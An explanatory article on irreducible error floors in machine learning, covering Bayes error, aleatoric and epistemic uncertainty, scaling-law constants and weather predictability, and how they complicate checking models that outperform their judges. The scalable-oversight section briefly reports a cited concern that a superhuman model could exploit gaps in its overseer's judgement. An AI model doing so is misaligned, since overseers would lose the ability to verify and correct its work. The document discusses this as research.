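# Irreducible error floors and the oversight of superhuman models

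## Errors that no predictor can avoid

In statistics and machine learning, an error floor is the lowest error rate that any predictor can reach on a given task, with given inputs and a given scoring method. A predictor is anything that takes a case and returns an answer, such as a doctor reading a scan, a weather model, or a language model working on a physics problem. Some of its mistakes come from ignorance, and better training or longer thought can remove them. Others would remain however good the predictor became, because the outcome is partly random, the input leaves out something that matters, or the recorded answer is wrong.

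As a model improves, its error rate may therefore fall towards zero or level off above it, depending on the task as well as the model. People who check the model's work can eventually stop if the errors disappear, but if the rate levels off, they have to plan for failures that become rare but continue, and distinguish those that no system could have avoided from those that point to a defect.

### The best possible classifier

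For tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, the floor is called the Bayes error. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, define it as the lowest expected error that any rule for turning inputs into answers could achieve on a given distribution of inputs and labels (the correct or recorded answers). This definition puts no limit on training data, model size or computing time, so the Bayes error is a property of the task and not of any model.

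The formula follows from asking what the best rule would do. Suppose it has, for each input *x*, the true probability *p(y|x)* of every label *y*. It must still give a single answer, and whichever label it picks will be wrong with a probability of one minus that label's probability. The best choice is the likeliest label. Averaging over inputs gives

$$\text{Bayes error} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,1 - \max_y\, p(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

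With only two labels, the lowest achievable error rate is the average probability of the less likely label for each input. It is zero when the input always determines the label. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), a paper on diagnosing pupils' misconceptions in algebra, proves the many-label version for a single input and shows that answering at random cannot beat it. For example, if two equally common mistaken rules lead pupils to the same wrong answer, and nothing else could explain that answer, no classifier that sees only the answer can identify the rule a pupil used more than half the time.

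In a hypothetical task with two possible labels, the evidence is clear in 80% of cases, and the most likely label is then right 99% of the time. In the other 20%, the evidence is ambiguous and the most likely label is right only 70% of the time. The ideal predictor errs on 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8% of cases, and this floor is called the Bayes error. A model that errs 10% of the time has 3.2 points of excess error, which is the most that any improvement can remove. A reported error rate of 4% on this task would mean that something is wrong with the test. Ishida and colleagues suggest the same check for real benchmarks, where a model that seems to beat the Bayes error may have overfitted the test set.

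The ideal predictor's mistakes are also very unevenly spread. Six of its 6.8 points come from the ambiguous fifth of cases.

### When the answers stop improving but the probabilities do not

An error rate measures only how often the top answer is wrong. Many predictors also assign a probability to each answer. The usual score for these probabilities is log loss, or cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. The loss grows as that probability falls and is very large when the probability is close to zero.

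Log loss has a floor of its own. Write *q(y|x)* for the model's probability. Since −log *q* equals −log *p* plus log(*p*/*q*), averaging over the true labels splits the expected loss into two terms, which Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, use to separate what a model could still learn from what it could not:

$$\text{expected log loss} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(\cdot \mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

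The first term is the average entropy of the true label distribution, which measures how widely the true probabilities spread over the possible labels. It is zero when one label is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Training cannot change this term because it does not depend on the model's probabilities. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's, which is the extra loss from predicting *q* when the true distribution is *p*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match.

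Accuracy can sit at its floor while this second term is still large, because accuracy depends only on which label the model ranks first. Here are three predictors for the 80/20 task. All three always choose the likeliest label, so none of them can become more accurate. (Log loss is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.)

| Predictor | Stated confidence, clear cases | Stated confidence, ambiguous cases | Error rate | Log loss |
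|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 99% | 70% | 6.8% | 0.167 |
| Same confidence everywhere | 93.2% | 93.2% | 6.8% | 0.248 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 99% | 6.8% | 0.323 |

More training could nearly halve the overconfident model's loss without changing any of its answers. This would still help a checker, because the model's confidence would be lower in the cases where it is likely to be wrong.

The middle row shows that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in finding the ambiguous cases. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right, and this predictor always states 93.2% and is right 93.2% of the time. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the general point that a constant predictor can be calibrated and still be far from the true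 probabilities. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits loss into calibration error and refinement error, which measures how much of the variation in the labels the predictions fail to capture. The same-confidence predictor has no calibration error, so all of its excess loss is refinement error.

Researchers cannot measure the two terms of the split separately on ordinary data, because they do not know the true label probabilities. Khorasani and colleagues therefore created synthetic data. They trained one image generator per class on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, using normalizing flows, a type of generator that let them compute the exact probability of any image. They then generated new images and calculated the true label probabilities with Bayes' rule. The Bayes error was 0.23% on this dataset and 4.03% on a second, harder one based on the ImageNet photo collection.

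In the animal world, the floor on log loss was 0.012 nats. As the training set grew from 100 images to 40,000, the KL term fell from 0.160 to 0.026 for a ResNet, but only from 0.131 to 0.117 for a vision transformer, levelling off at nearly ten times the floor. A flattening curve is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned all it can, because the model may have stopped learning while there was still more to learn. These numbers are exact only for the synthetic images, and estimating a floor on real data requires other methods.

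### Three sources of a floor

**Random outcomes** are the most obvious source of unavoidable error. Nobody can reliably predict a fair coin toss, and a forecaster who has the correct probability of rain will still be wrong on some days.

**Inputs that omit relevant information** have the same effect on the score. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk et al., 2023) uses a die to show how close missing information is to randomness. The roll is random to someone with no measurements, but predictable to someone who has measured the die's starting position and every rotation. In the algebra example, adding a second exercise on which the two mistaken rules give different answers would remove the error floor.

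**Wrong answer keys** are different because they can make a perfect predictor appear to make errors. An answer key is the set of recorded answers or tests used to mark a model, and label noise means wrong or inconsistent answers in the key or in the training data. Ushio and colleagues describe a case where two classes never overlap, so the input always determines the true class, but the recorded label flips with some fixed probability. If 3% of labels flip, a perfect predictor scores 97%, so its measured error is 3% even though its real error is zero.

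The first two sources cause mistakes with consequences in the world, such as a patient getting the wrong treatment, while the third concerns the measurement. A checker who confuses the two kinds will either look for a defect in a sound model or dismiss a real failure as noise.

Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities given the inputs. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities. They correspond to the two terms of the log loss split. Textbooks often call the first irreducible and the second reducible, but researchers dispute this, including Young (2026) in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Neither term distinguishes randomness in the world from errors in the answer key. If a model is trained and scored on flipped labels, the resulting uncertainty looks aleatoric from the data available to it.

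*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) sorts tasks by whether the prompt determines what counts as a correct output. It does for formal proofs, arithmetic and code with a complete specification, so these tasks have no error floor. Factual questions, medical diagnosis and code with a vague specification have a floor that extra context could in principle remove. Majumdar argues that no amount of context would remove the floor for creative writing or open-ended advice, because readers disagree about what a right answer is. The floor also depends on how outputs are scored. Many different programs meet the same specification, so requiring a match with one reference program creates a floor that a suite of tests would not.

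An error floor of zero does not guarantee that a real model will ever reach it. The Bayes error assumes a predictor with unlimited computing time, so it is zero for any well-posed mathematical question, including those that no existing system can answer. For these questions, the theory implies only that every mistake is excess error.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) illustrates all of these problems. It gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web access, got 49 right. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, the agent's answer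 was right in every such case. Two other prompts had not fully specified a convention, which is a gap in the input, and the graders allowed for the conventions that the agents had chosen.

Even the one remaining failure is hard to attribute to ignorance alone. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The problem's author had started from the equation, while the agent saw only the curve, and the intended solution fits the prompt only loosely. Fifty problems with a single run per agent are too few to estimate any error floor, but they do show that a raw count of wrong answers combines errors with different causes.

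### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

Excess error can be divided further into bias, the part that repeats across a model's attempts, and variance, the part that changes from attempt to attempt. Statisticians traditionally define both by imagining the same model retrained on fresh data, and add a third term for irreducible noise. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead put the same question to a fixed model many times and assume the noise is zero. Under their approach, a model that picks the same wrong option every time has bias but no variance, while a model that scatters its answers over the options has variance.

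The distinction matters because a model can have excess error without lacking knowledge. In the 80/20 task, a model could have exactly the right probabilities but draw its answer at random in proportion to them, much as language models sample their output. It would err on 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%, of clear cases and 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of ambiguous ones, for an overall error rate of 10.0%. The full 3.2 points of excess come from this random sampling, and always choosing the most likely label would remove them without teaching the model anything.

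### Checking a model that outperforms its judges

A superhuman model here means one that outperforms the best available human judges on a task. Overseeing it means judging its work, then accepting, rejecting or correcting that work, or training the model on the verdicts. The overseer may be a person, another model or a procedure that combines the two. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) requires an oversight method to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning or computation being assessed. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

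In the standard example, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a model produces a million lines of extremely complicated code, and a person has to judge whether the code follows the user's intentions and is safe to run. The person can't look up the right answer unless someone has been able to work it out and trust the result. Burns and colleagues had true labels for their experiments, but noted that there will be none for tasks humans cannot evaluate. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls this lack of reliable supervision a fundamental challenge, and adds that a superhuman model could exploit the gaps in its overseer's judgement.

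The physics test came close to this situation. Experts had written the answer key, but it was wrong on several problems that the agent got right. The researchers discovered these errors because the experts could recheck their own work where the agent disagreed with the key. An overseer further behind the model could not count on catching errors this way.

Such an overseer directly observes only its disagreements with the model. Suppose the model errs on 1% of yes-or-no questions, the overseer errs on 5%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 5.9% of the questions, and the overseer will be wrong in roughly five out of six of those disagreements.

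## What "irreducible" depends on

The 6.8% floor in the 80/20 task applies only to predictors limited to the original evidence. Suppose a second test settles half of the ambiguous cases, raising the accuracy of the most likely label in those cases from 70% to 99%. Clear cases then make up 90% of the total, and the ideal predictor errs on 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9% of cases. A model that had reached the old floor and still doesn't use the second test now has 2.9 points of excess error, even though the cases are the same.

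A new input can make learning harder, but it can never raise the floor, because the ideal predictor could ignore it. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of two classes that overlap when plotted on one feature and separate when a second is added. The second feature lowers the aleatoric uncertainty. It also spreads the same data over a larger space with more empty regions, which raises the epistemic uncertainty, so a real model's error could rise even though the floor is lower.

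What a predictor can achieve also depends on where its training data come from and how much computation it can use.

### A hidden bit that more data cannot reveal

Young uses a very small example to show why the source of the data matters. A hidden bit, *J*, is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. The input, *X*, can be 0 or 1. At *X* = 0, every label is a fair coin flip, whatever *J* is. At *X* = 1, the label equals *J*. The training data all come from *X* = 0, but the model must predict a label at *X* = 1.

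The coin flips at *X* = 0 carry no information about *J*, so even after a million training examples there, the model will be wrong at *X* = 1 with probability one half. After observing a single label at *X* = 1, which reveals *J*, the model need never be wrong there again. Similarly, if a drug had a property that affected only children, a trial that enrolled only adults would not reveal it, however many adults it enrolled.

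The standard way to measure the two kinds of uncertainty splits the total for a new label *Y*, given training data *D*, as follows:

$$\underbrace{H(Y \mid D)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(Y \mid J, D)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(J; Y \mid D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew *J*. The epistemic term is the mutual information between *J* and the label, which measures how much knowing *J* would reduce uncertainty about the label. In Young's example, *J* determines the label, so the aleatoric term is zero. The epistemic term is log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large the training set.

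The measure classifies all of the uncertainty as epistemic, with an aleatoric term of zero. But epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that disappears with more training data, and none of this uncertainty does, so under that definition all of it would have to be aleatoric. Young's theorem is that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

Young accepts that many researchers, if asked, would say "reducible" has always meant reducible by some data from somewhere, but points out that reducibility then depends on which data one can collect. Many practical systems also assume the narrower meaning, reducible by more data from the same source. Some active-learning systems, which choose their own training examples, respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of that data, which would achieve nothing in this example.

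Young therefore replaces the two categories with three:

| Kind of uncertainty | What removes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, given the inputs | The next coin flip at *X* = 0 |
| Epistemic, reducible by more samples | More data from the same source | The bias of an unfamiliar coin at *X* = 0 |
| Epistemic, reducible only by another source | Data from somewhere else | The value of *J* |

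All three can affect the same problem. In a noisier version of the example, the label at *X* = 1 matches *J* only 90% of the time. A model with data only from *X* = 0 still errs half the time, while one given *J* errs 10% of the time. By Young's bounds, ten labels from *X* = 1 would cut the epistemic term from 0.37 nats to at most 0.006.

Real datasets rarely have a complete gap like this, but a nearly complete gap has much the same effect. If one training example in a million came from *X* = 1 in the noisy version, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty would remain until the dataset had about 780,000 examples.

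The gap is also hard to detect from the model's behaviour. A common check is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of ignorance. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version, and their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats while the true epistemic term stayed at 0.37. The networks had all learned the same hedged answer, which also passes calibration checks that average over both possible values of *J*. Labels from *X* = 1 in a single world would expose the problem, but those observations are missing.

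### Whether noise belongs to the data

The standard view treats aleatoric uncertainty as a property of the data. Researchers usually cite Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), for the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares how physicists and machine-learning researchers use these terms, reports that most of the literature links aleatoric uncertainty to the variation across many repetitions of an experiment. A good argument for this view is that once the inputs are fixed, the true probability of each label is a fact about the world, and no choice of model can change it.

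Someone has to choose the inputs. According to *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026), the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a decision about where to stop refining the analysis. It is also easy to mistake a model's failings for noise. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2026) argues that methods that do not account for a model's bias overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

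Other critics think the two categories themselves are badly defined. In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Michael Kirchhof, Gjergji Kasneci and Enkelejda Kasneci describe a learner that has narrowed its options to two models. One gives a positive label probability 0 and the other gives it probability 1. A model facing Young's hidden bit is in the same position. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models would say it is at its maximum here, while those who define it by the number of plausible models would say it is close to zero. The post also cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues on twelve estimation methods. The supposedly separate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the methods were mostly measuring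 the same thing twice.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use two words for more than two quantities, such as the spread of the data, the model's own uncertainty and its actual performance. They propose starting from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty, *h*, is then the loss that the model expects from its best available action. If *p<sub>n</sub>* is the model's prediction after *n* observations and *p<sub>∞</sub>* its prediction after unlimited further data, then

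$$\underbrace{h[p_n]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}\,h[p_\infty]}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,h[p_\infty]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

The split depends on the loss function, the learning method and the policy for collecting data. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that the policy can stop mattering in the limit, but only under strict conditions, including a correct model, exact updating and data from all over the input space. Young's training set does not meet the condition on input coverage.

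The best reply to the critics is that this formula still has an irreducible term, which is well defined once someone specifies the conditions. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) reports a related defence by Sale and colleagues, also from 2026, that the distinction itself is sound and the apparent failures come from particular mathematical frameworks. That seems right for a fully specified task. The criticism still applies to anyone who calls an error irreducible without giving the conditions. Alamri and colleagues also add the model's capacity and computation to the things that can change the model's uncertainty.

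In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) argue that nobody can measure how much prediction error is truly irreducible, because nobody knows what data people will be able to collect in future. They divide the error into parts caused by an imperfect model, badly measured outcomes, and missing or badly measured inputs, plus a random remainder. Only the remainder is truly irreducible. Their main example is research on people's lives. Predictions from conventional social surveys have been poor, but newer work with administrative records and children's autobiographical essays has begun to do much better. Predictability also depends on the question, since it is easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when.

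This is a good reason not to call an outcome unpredictable just because current models predict it badly. But it does not rule out estimating a floor for a particular set of inputs, which is usually what a person making a decision needs. For example, a hospital has to plan around the tests it can run this year, even if better ones will exist in ten years.

A more extreme view is that almost all supposed randomness comes from a lack of skill or measurement. *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for this view. (The forum's moderators later delisted it because a language model had written much of the text.) The post appeals to Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that knows the position of every particle and every force acting on it. The demon could predict coin flips, dice and thermal noise, since they all follow deterministic laws. The post allows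 quantum measurement as a possible exception, but notes that some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic too.

The replies to the post are more persuasive than the post itself. They raise two problems, and nobody could build a demon that escapes them. One commenter says a prediction of how atoms move in a gas would fail after 30 or 40 collisions if the measurements missed the gravitational effect of moving one electron's mass by the smallest meaningful distance at the edge of the visible universe. An air molecule collides about 6 billion times a second, so by this estimate the prediction would last roughly 7 billionths of a second. Another commenter points out that chaos amplifies microscopic differences, so quantum randomness can affect everyday events, possibly even a coin flip.

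We can use probabilities without settling this argument. *It's all in your head* (2026) treats every probability as a rational degree of belief, even when the uncertainty comes from chance. If someone knows only that an outcome occurs with a certain long-run frequency, and has no reason to treat one trial differently from another, that frequency should be their probability for the next trial, whether or not a demon could make a better prediction.

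### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long held that forecasts of the weather on a particular day lose their skill after about two weeks. The usual explanation is the butterfly effect, in which tiny errors at small scales grow very quickly and spread to larger ones, so each improvement in measuring the starting conditions extends the forecast by less. One estimate from physics-based models is that a tenfold reduction in today's starting errors would extend skill in the middle latitudes to only about 15 days. Machine-learning models have recently given researchers new ways to test this proposed limit.

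Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. This cut the ten-day error by an average of 86% across 732 start times in 2020. For 61 of those start times, they fitted the starting conditions to 32 days of weather, and the forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim think the most natural explanation is that the atmosphere is at least this predictable at large scales.

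Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to choose GraphCast's starting conditions, and conditions chosen with hindsight can carry information about the outcome or compensate for faults in the model. To test this, they gave the same starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather. At four days its average error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, which suggests that the adjustments partly corrected the starting conditions and partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults. They also say that nobody yet has a way to find such conditions in real time. Their result comes from changing the inputs, so it does not lower the error floor for a forecast made from today's observations.

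Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. Machine-learning weather models generally lack the butterfly effect, which they trace to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They trained twelve networks with the same architecture on Lorenz 96, a simplified mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that saw only the slow variables at widely spaced times forecast those variables well, and small errors in their starting conditions grew slowly. Networks that saw all the variables at every time step showed something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

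The same trade-off appeared in the published versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time had useful skill for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that moves one hour at a time, but the one-hour version's errors grew more like those in physics-based models. Slow error growth in a learned model is therefore weak evidence about the atmosphere.

The Lorenz 96 result also shows that a model's actual error can be higher even when its floor is not. The networks with access to every variable had more information, so their floor cannot have been higher, and their additional error must have been excess error. The models that forecast best did so partly because their training data omitted details that were hard to use.

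None of this establishes the true limit. Vonich and Hakim have made it less certain that the atmosphere itself imposes a two-week limit, but they have not shown that a forecaster could forecast further ahead.

### Limits on computation

A predictor may have all the information it needs and still lack the time to use it. The Bayes error ignores this problem. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a kind of entropy that does not. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to data *X* within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

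$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log 1/P(X)] \,\big\}$$

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. For the chosen program, the second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how random the data look to an observer with that much time. Finzi and colleagues call the chosen program's length epiplexity, the amount of structure that such an observer can learn.

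The two kinds of entropy can differ enormously. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string, which no efficient algorithm can reliably tell apart from coin flips. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million. The ordinary entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed against the start of the string, and then almost certainly predict the rest without error. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for efficient observers, the time-bounded entropy of such output is close to its full length. These observers can do little better than guess, with an error rate near 50%. (The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as does much of modern cryptography.)

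Anyone with the seed could predict the string quickly. Either the seed or much more computation can therefore remove the uncertainty, which makes it hard to assign to one of the traditional categories.

Finzi and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained language models on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and those of its neighbours. The models saw a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. The starting row determines the answer, so the Bayes error is zero for every rule. The models learned rule 15 quickly, kept improving on rule 54 as they used more computation, and made no progress on rule 30. Someone who saw only the loss curve for rule 30 could easily conclude that the data were pure noise.

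Well-posed mathematical questions also have an error floor of zero, so uncertainty about them is only missing skill. If a model gives a provable statement a 70% chance of being true, its own reasoning is the limit. A longer search or a better idea could lead it to a proof, which a proof checker can then confirm. No amount of thought would remove the uncertainty from a forecast of the weather in two months if the observations do not contain the answer.

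### What greater capability can change

If the inputs, the source of data and the available computation stay the same, greater capability reduces only epistemic error. This is true by definition, because any error that a better predictor could remove counts as epistemic and the rest counts as aleatoric, so we can't use it to predict how far error rates will fall as models improve.

The assumption that the available information is fixed is often false for a model that can run tests, ask questions or gather data. The ICLR post gives the example of a chatbot whose user has left out something important. The uncertainty is irreducible given only the conversation so far, but the chatbot can ask a follow-up question. The post adapts an argument by the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen to say that the uncertainty counts as epistemic, or reducible, until the chatbot stops asking, and becomes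 epistemic again if it thinks of another question. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue for a similar reason that the traditional categories of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are too limited for language models that interact with users.

In the 80/20 task, a model that uses the original evidence perfectly but cannot order the second test will err 6.8% of the time. A model that uses the evidence less accurately, with one percentage point of excess error, will err only 4.9% of the time if it can order the test. Part of its advantage comes from recognising when to order it. If the second test adds nothing in the clear cases, the model needs it only for the ambiguous 20%.

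A model cannot always gather more data, because some tests are too expensive or dangerous, some records are private, and some outcomes depend on events that have not happened yet. But when it can, an error floor calculated from the original inputs no longer limits its performance.

The error floor may still limit the person checking the work. In about 3% of all cases, the second test would lead the model to choose the label that had looked less likely. An overseer who saw only the original evidence would tend to mark these answers as mistakes, although nearly all would be right.

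## How an error floor is measured

We could calculate the floor of the 80/20 task because we were given its probabilities. A researcher who wants to know how much a model could still improve on a real task usually has only the inputs, the recorded answers and the model's scores. The three main ways to estimate a floor are to extend the model's learning curve to its limit, to build an artificial task with known probabilities, and to use the disagreement among people who answer the same question. All three can give badly wrong estimates, for different reasons.

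### Extending a learning curve

The cheapest method starts from scores that developers already have, such as the loss of one model trained on different amounts of data, or of several models of different sizes. They fit a curve of the form

$$L(x) = E + A\,x^{-\alpha}$$

where *x* is the amount of data, parameters or computation. The second term is a power law, which shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in *x*. The constant *E* is the loss that remains as *x* grows without limit, so it serves as the estimate of the floor.

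The difficulty is that *E* lies outside the range of the data. Suppose a developer trains a model on three datasets, each ten times larger than the last, and gets losses *L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub> and *L*<sub>3</sub>. Exactly one curve passes through the three points, and its constant is

$$E = \frac{L_1 L_3 - L_2^2}{L_1 + L_3 - 2L_2}$$

Both the top and the bottom of this fraction are small differences between larger numbers, so a tiny error in one measurement has a large effect:

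| Measured losses | Constant | Excess loss on the largest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 2.70, 2.18, 1.95 | 1.77 | 0.18 |
| 2.70, 2.20, 1.95 | 1.70 | 0.25 |
| 2.70, 2.22, 1.95 | 1.60 | 0.35 |

The middle loss changes by less than 2% from the top row to the bottom, while the apparent room for improvement nearly doubles. Real fits use dozens of models, which helps, but it is still hard to tell a low constant that the curve approaches slowly from a high constant that it approaches quickly.

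Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much the predictions of well-fitting curves can differ. Their algorithm divides the possible curves into regions and discards every region that cannot contain a good fit, which leaves all the curves that fit nearly as well as the best one. On synthetic data, they found two curves within 1% of the best possible fit whose predictions of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6, at 300 times the scale of the largest model in the data. On four real datasets, predictions from curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's curve differed by factors of 14 to 146. These are differences in forecasts and not in *E* alone, but a developer who reports a single fitted constant hides the same ambiguity.

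In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss of language models with a formula that had no constant, so the predicted loss fell towards zero. In 2022, the Chinchilla paper by Hoffmann and colleagues added a constant, *E*, and estimated it at 1.69 nats per token (a token is a word or part of a word). *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) repeats the usual interpretation that *E* is the entropy of natural text and would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data.

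Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the 2022 data from the published plots and got 1.82 instead. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The original confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 experiments, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably ran fewer than 500.

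A recent estimate of the error floor still leaves a wide range. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from publicly released models to a constant of 0.593 bits per byte of text. The best model in the comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, has a loss of 0.638, and the paper tries both numbers as the floor. About 7% of that model's loss is excess if the floor is 0.593, and none is if the floor is 0.638.

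Both numbers apply to models that see 512 bytes of context, which is less than a page. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) finds that the entropy of the next token keeps falling as the model sees more of the preceding text, and that it falls at a similar rate for different kinds of model. The error floor for text therefore depends on how much context the model sees, and is lower for a model given the whole chapter than for one given only the last sentence.

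### A plateau well above the noise

Even a perfectly fitted constant might not be the floor, because it is the limit for one type of model trained on one type of data, and it includes everything that this type of model cannot learn. To find out how much of the constant comes from this limitation, someone has to measure the noise separately.

Chemists can do this for solubility, the amount of a substance that will dissolve in a given liquid at a given temperature, because different laboratories have often measured the same combination. *SC3* (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compiles 101,535 measurements covering 1,327 substances and 206 solvents. It records solubility as a base-10 logarithm, so an error of one log unit means a factor of ten.

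Many chemists had assumed that measurements from different laboratories disagree by 0.6 to 0.8 log units, and that no model could have a smaller error. Ramani and colleagues compared independent measurements for 481 pairs of substance and solvent and found an average disagreement of 0.106. They argue that the older figure describes the worst cases. The best of the 31 models they tested had an error of 0.56 on new substances, which is below the old limit but about five times the new figure.

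They then trained four models on increasing fractions of the data and fitted the constant-plus-power-law curve to each model's errors on three test sets. This gave twelve constants, which they compared with the noise in repeated measurements from the same test sets. Every constant was well above the noise, by between 0.28 and 0.80 log units. (The paper's text gives 0.77 as the largest gap, but its table includes one of 0.798.) According to the fitted curves, more data of the same kind would never bring any of these models' errors down to the level of the noise.

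Some of these gaps are much more reliable than others. For new combinations in familiar solvents, the curves fit closely and the gaps are all about 0.3. The smallest gap, 0.28, comes from a poor fit that explains only 13% of the variation in the errors. Its exponent is 0.01, so halving the part of the error that more data should remove would take 2<sup>100</sup> times as much data. The estimated constant, 0.292, is less than half the model's error of about 0.66 with the full dataset, so it is very weak evidence of where the error would level off.

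The measured noise was only 0.008 log units in one test set, but Ramani and colleagues had limited that set to combinations the laboratories already agreed on. Comparisons between laboratories also miss any error that all of them share.

The main conclusion still holds despite these problems, because changing the training moved the plateau. Ramani and colleagues pretrained a neural network on about a million solvation energies, a related quantity that chemists can compute without a laboratory, and then trained it on the solubility data. Its error was 0.755 on the test set where the laboratories agreed. The fitted limit for the same type of network without pretraining was 0.787, supposedly the lowest error it could reach with unlimited solubility data. Data from another source removed error that more solubility data would not have removed, as with Young's hidden bit.

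### Building a world with known probabilities

Khorasani and colleagues avoided extrapolation by generating the data themselves. Their floors are exact because of how the image generators work. A normalizing flow is a reversible function *f* that turns an image *x* into a list of numbers of the same length. Training adjusts *f* until these numbers follow a standard bell curve, and running the function backwards on random draws from the bell curve produces new images. Since *f* is reversible, the probability density of an image under the generator for class *y* is

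$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p_Z\big(f_y(x)\big) + \log\left|\det J_{f_y}(x)\right|$$

The first term is the log density of the converted numbers under the bell curve. The second corrects for how much the function stretches or compresses the space around the image. If cats, dogs and wild animals are equally common, the probability that an image shows a cat is the cat generator's density for that image divided by the sum of the three generators' densities.

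This gives a floor for each image and for the whole task. The average floor is 0.012 nats for the animals and 0.10 nats for the harder world based on ImageNet. Knowing each image's floor also helps in choosing training data. When Khorasani and colleagues chose new training images by how far the classifier's predictions were from the true probabilities, its accuracy rose 1.6 times as much as when they chose the images with the least confident predictions. Many of those low-confidence images were ambiguous, so labelling them improved accuracy little.

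Khorasani and colleagues also claim that the excess loss keeps shrinking after the total loss appears to have levelled off, because the floor dominates the total when the dataset is large. Their own numbers for the animal world don't support this:

| Classifier trained on 40,000 images | Floor (nats) | Excess (nats) | Floor's share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.012 | 0.026 | 32% |
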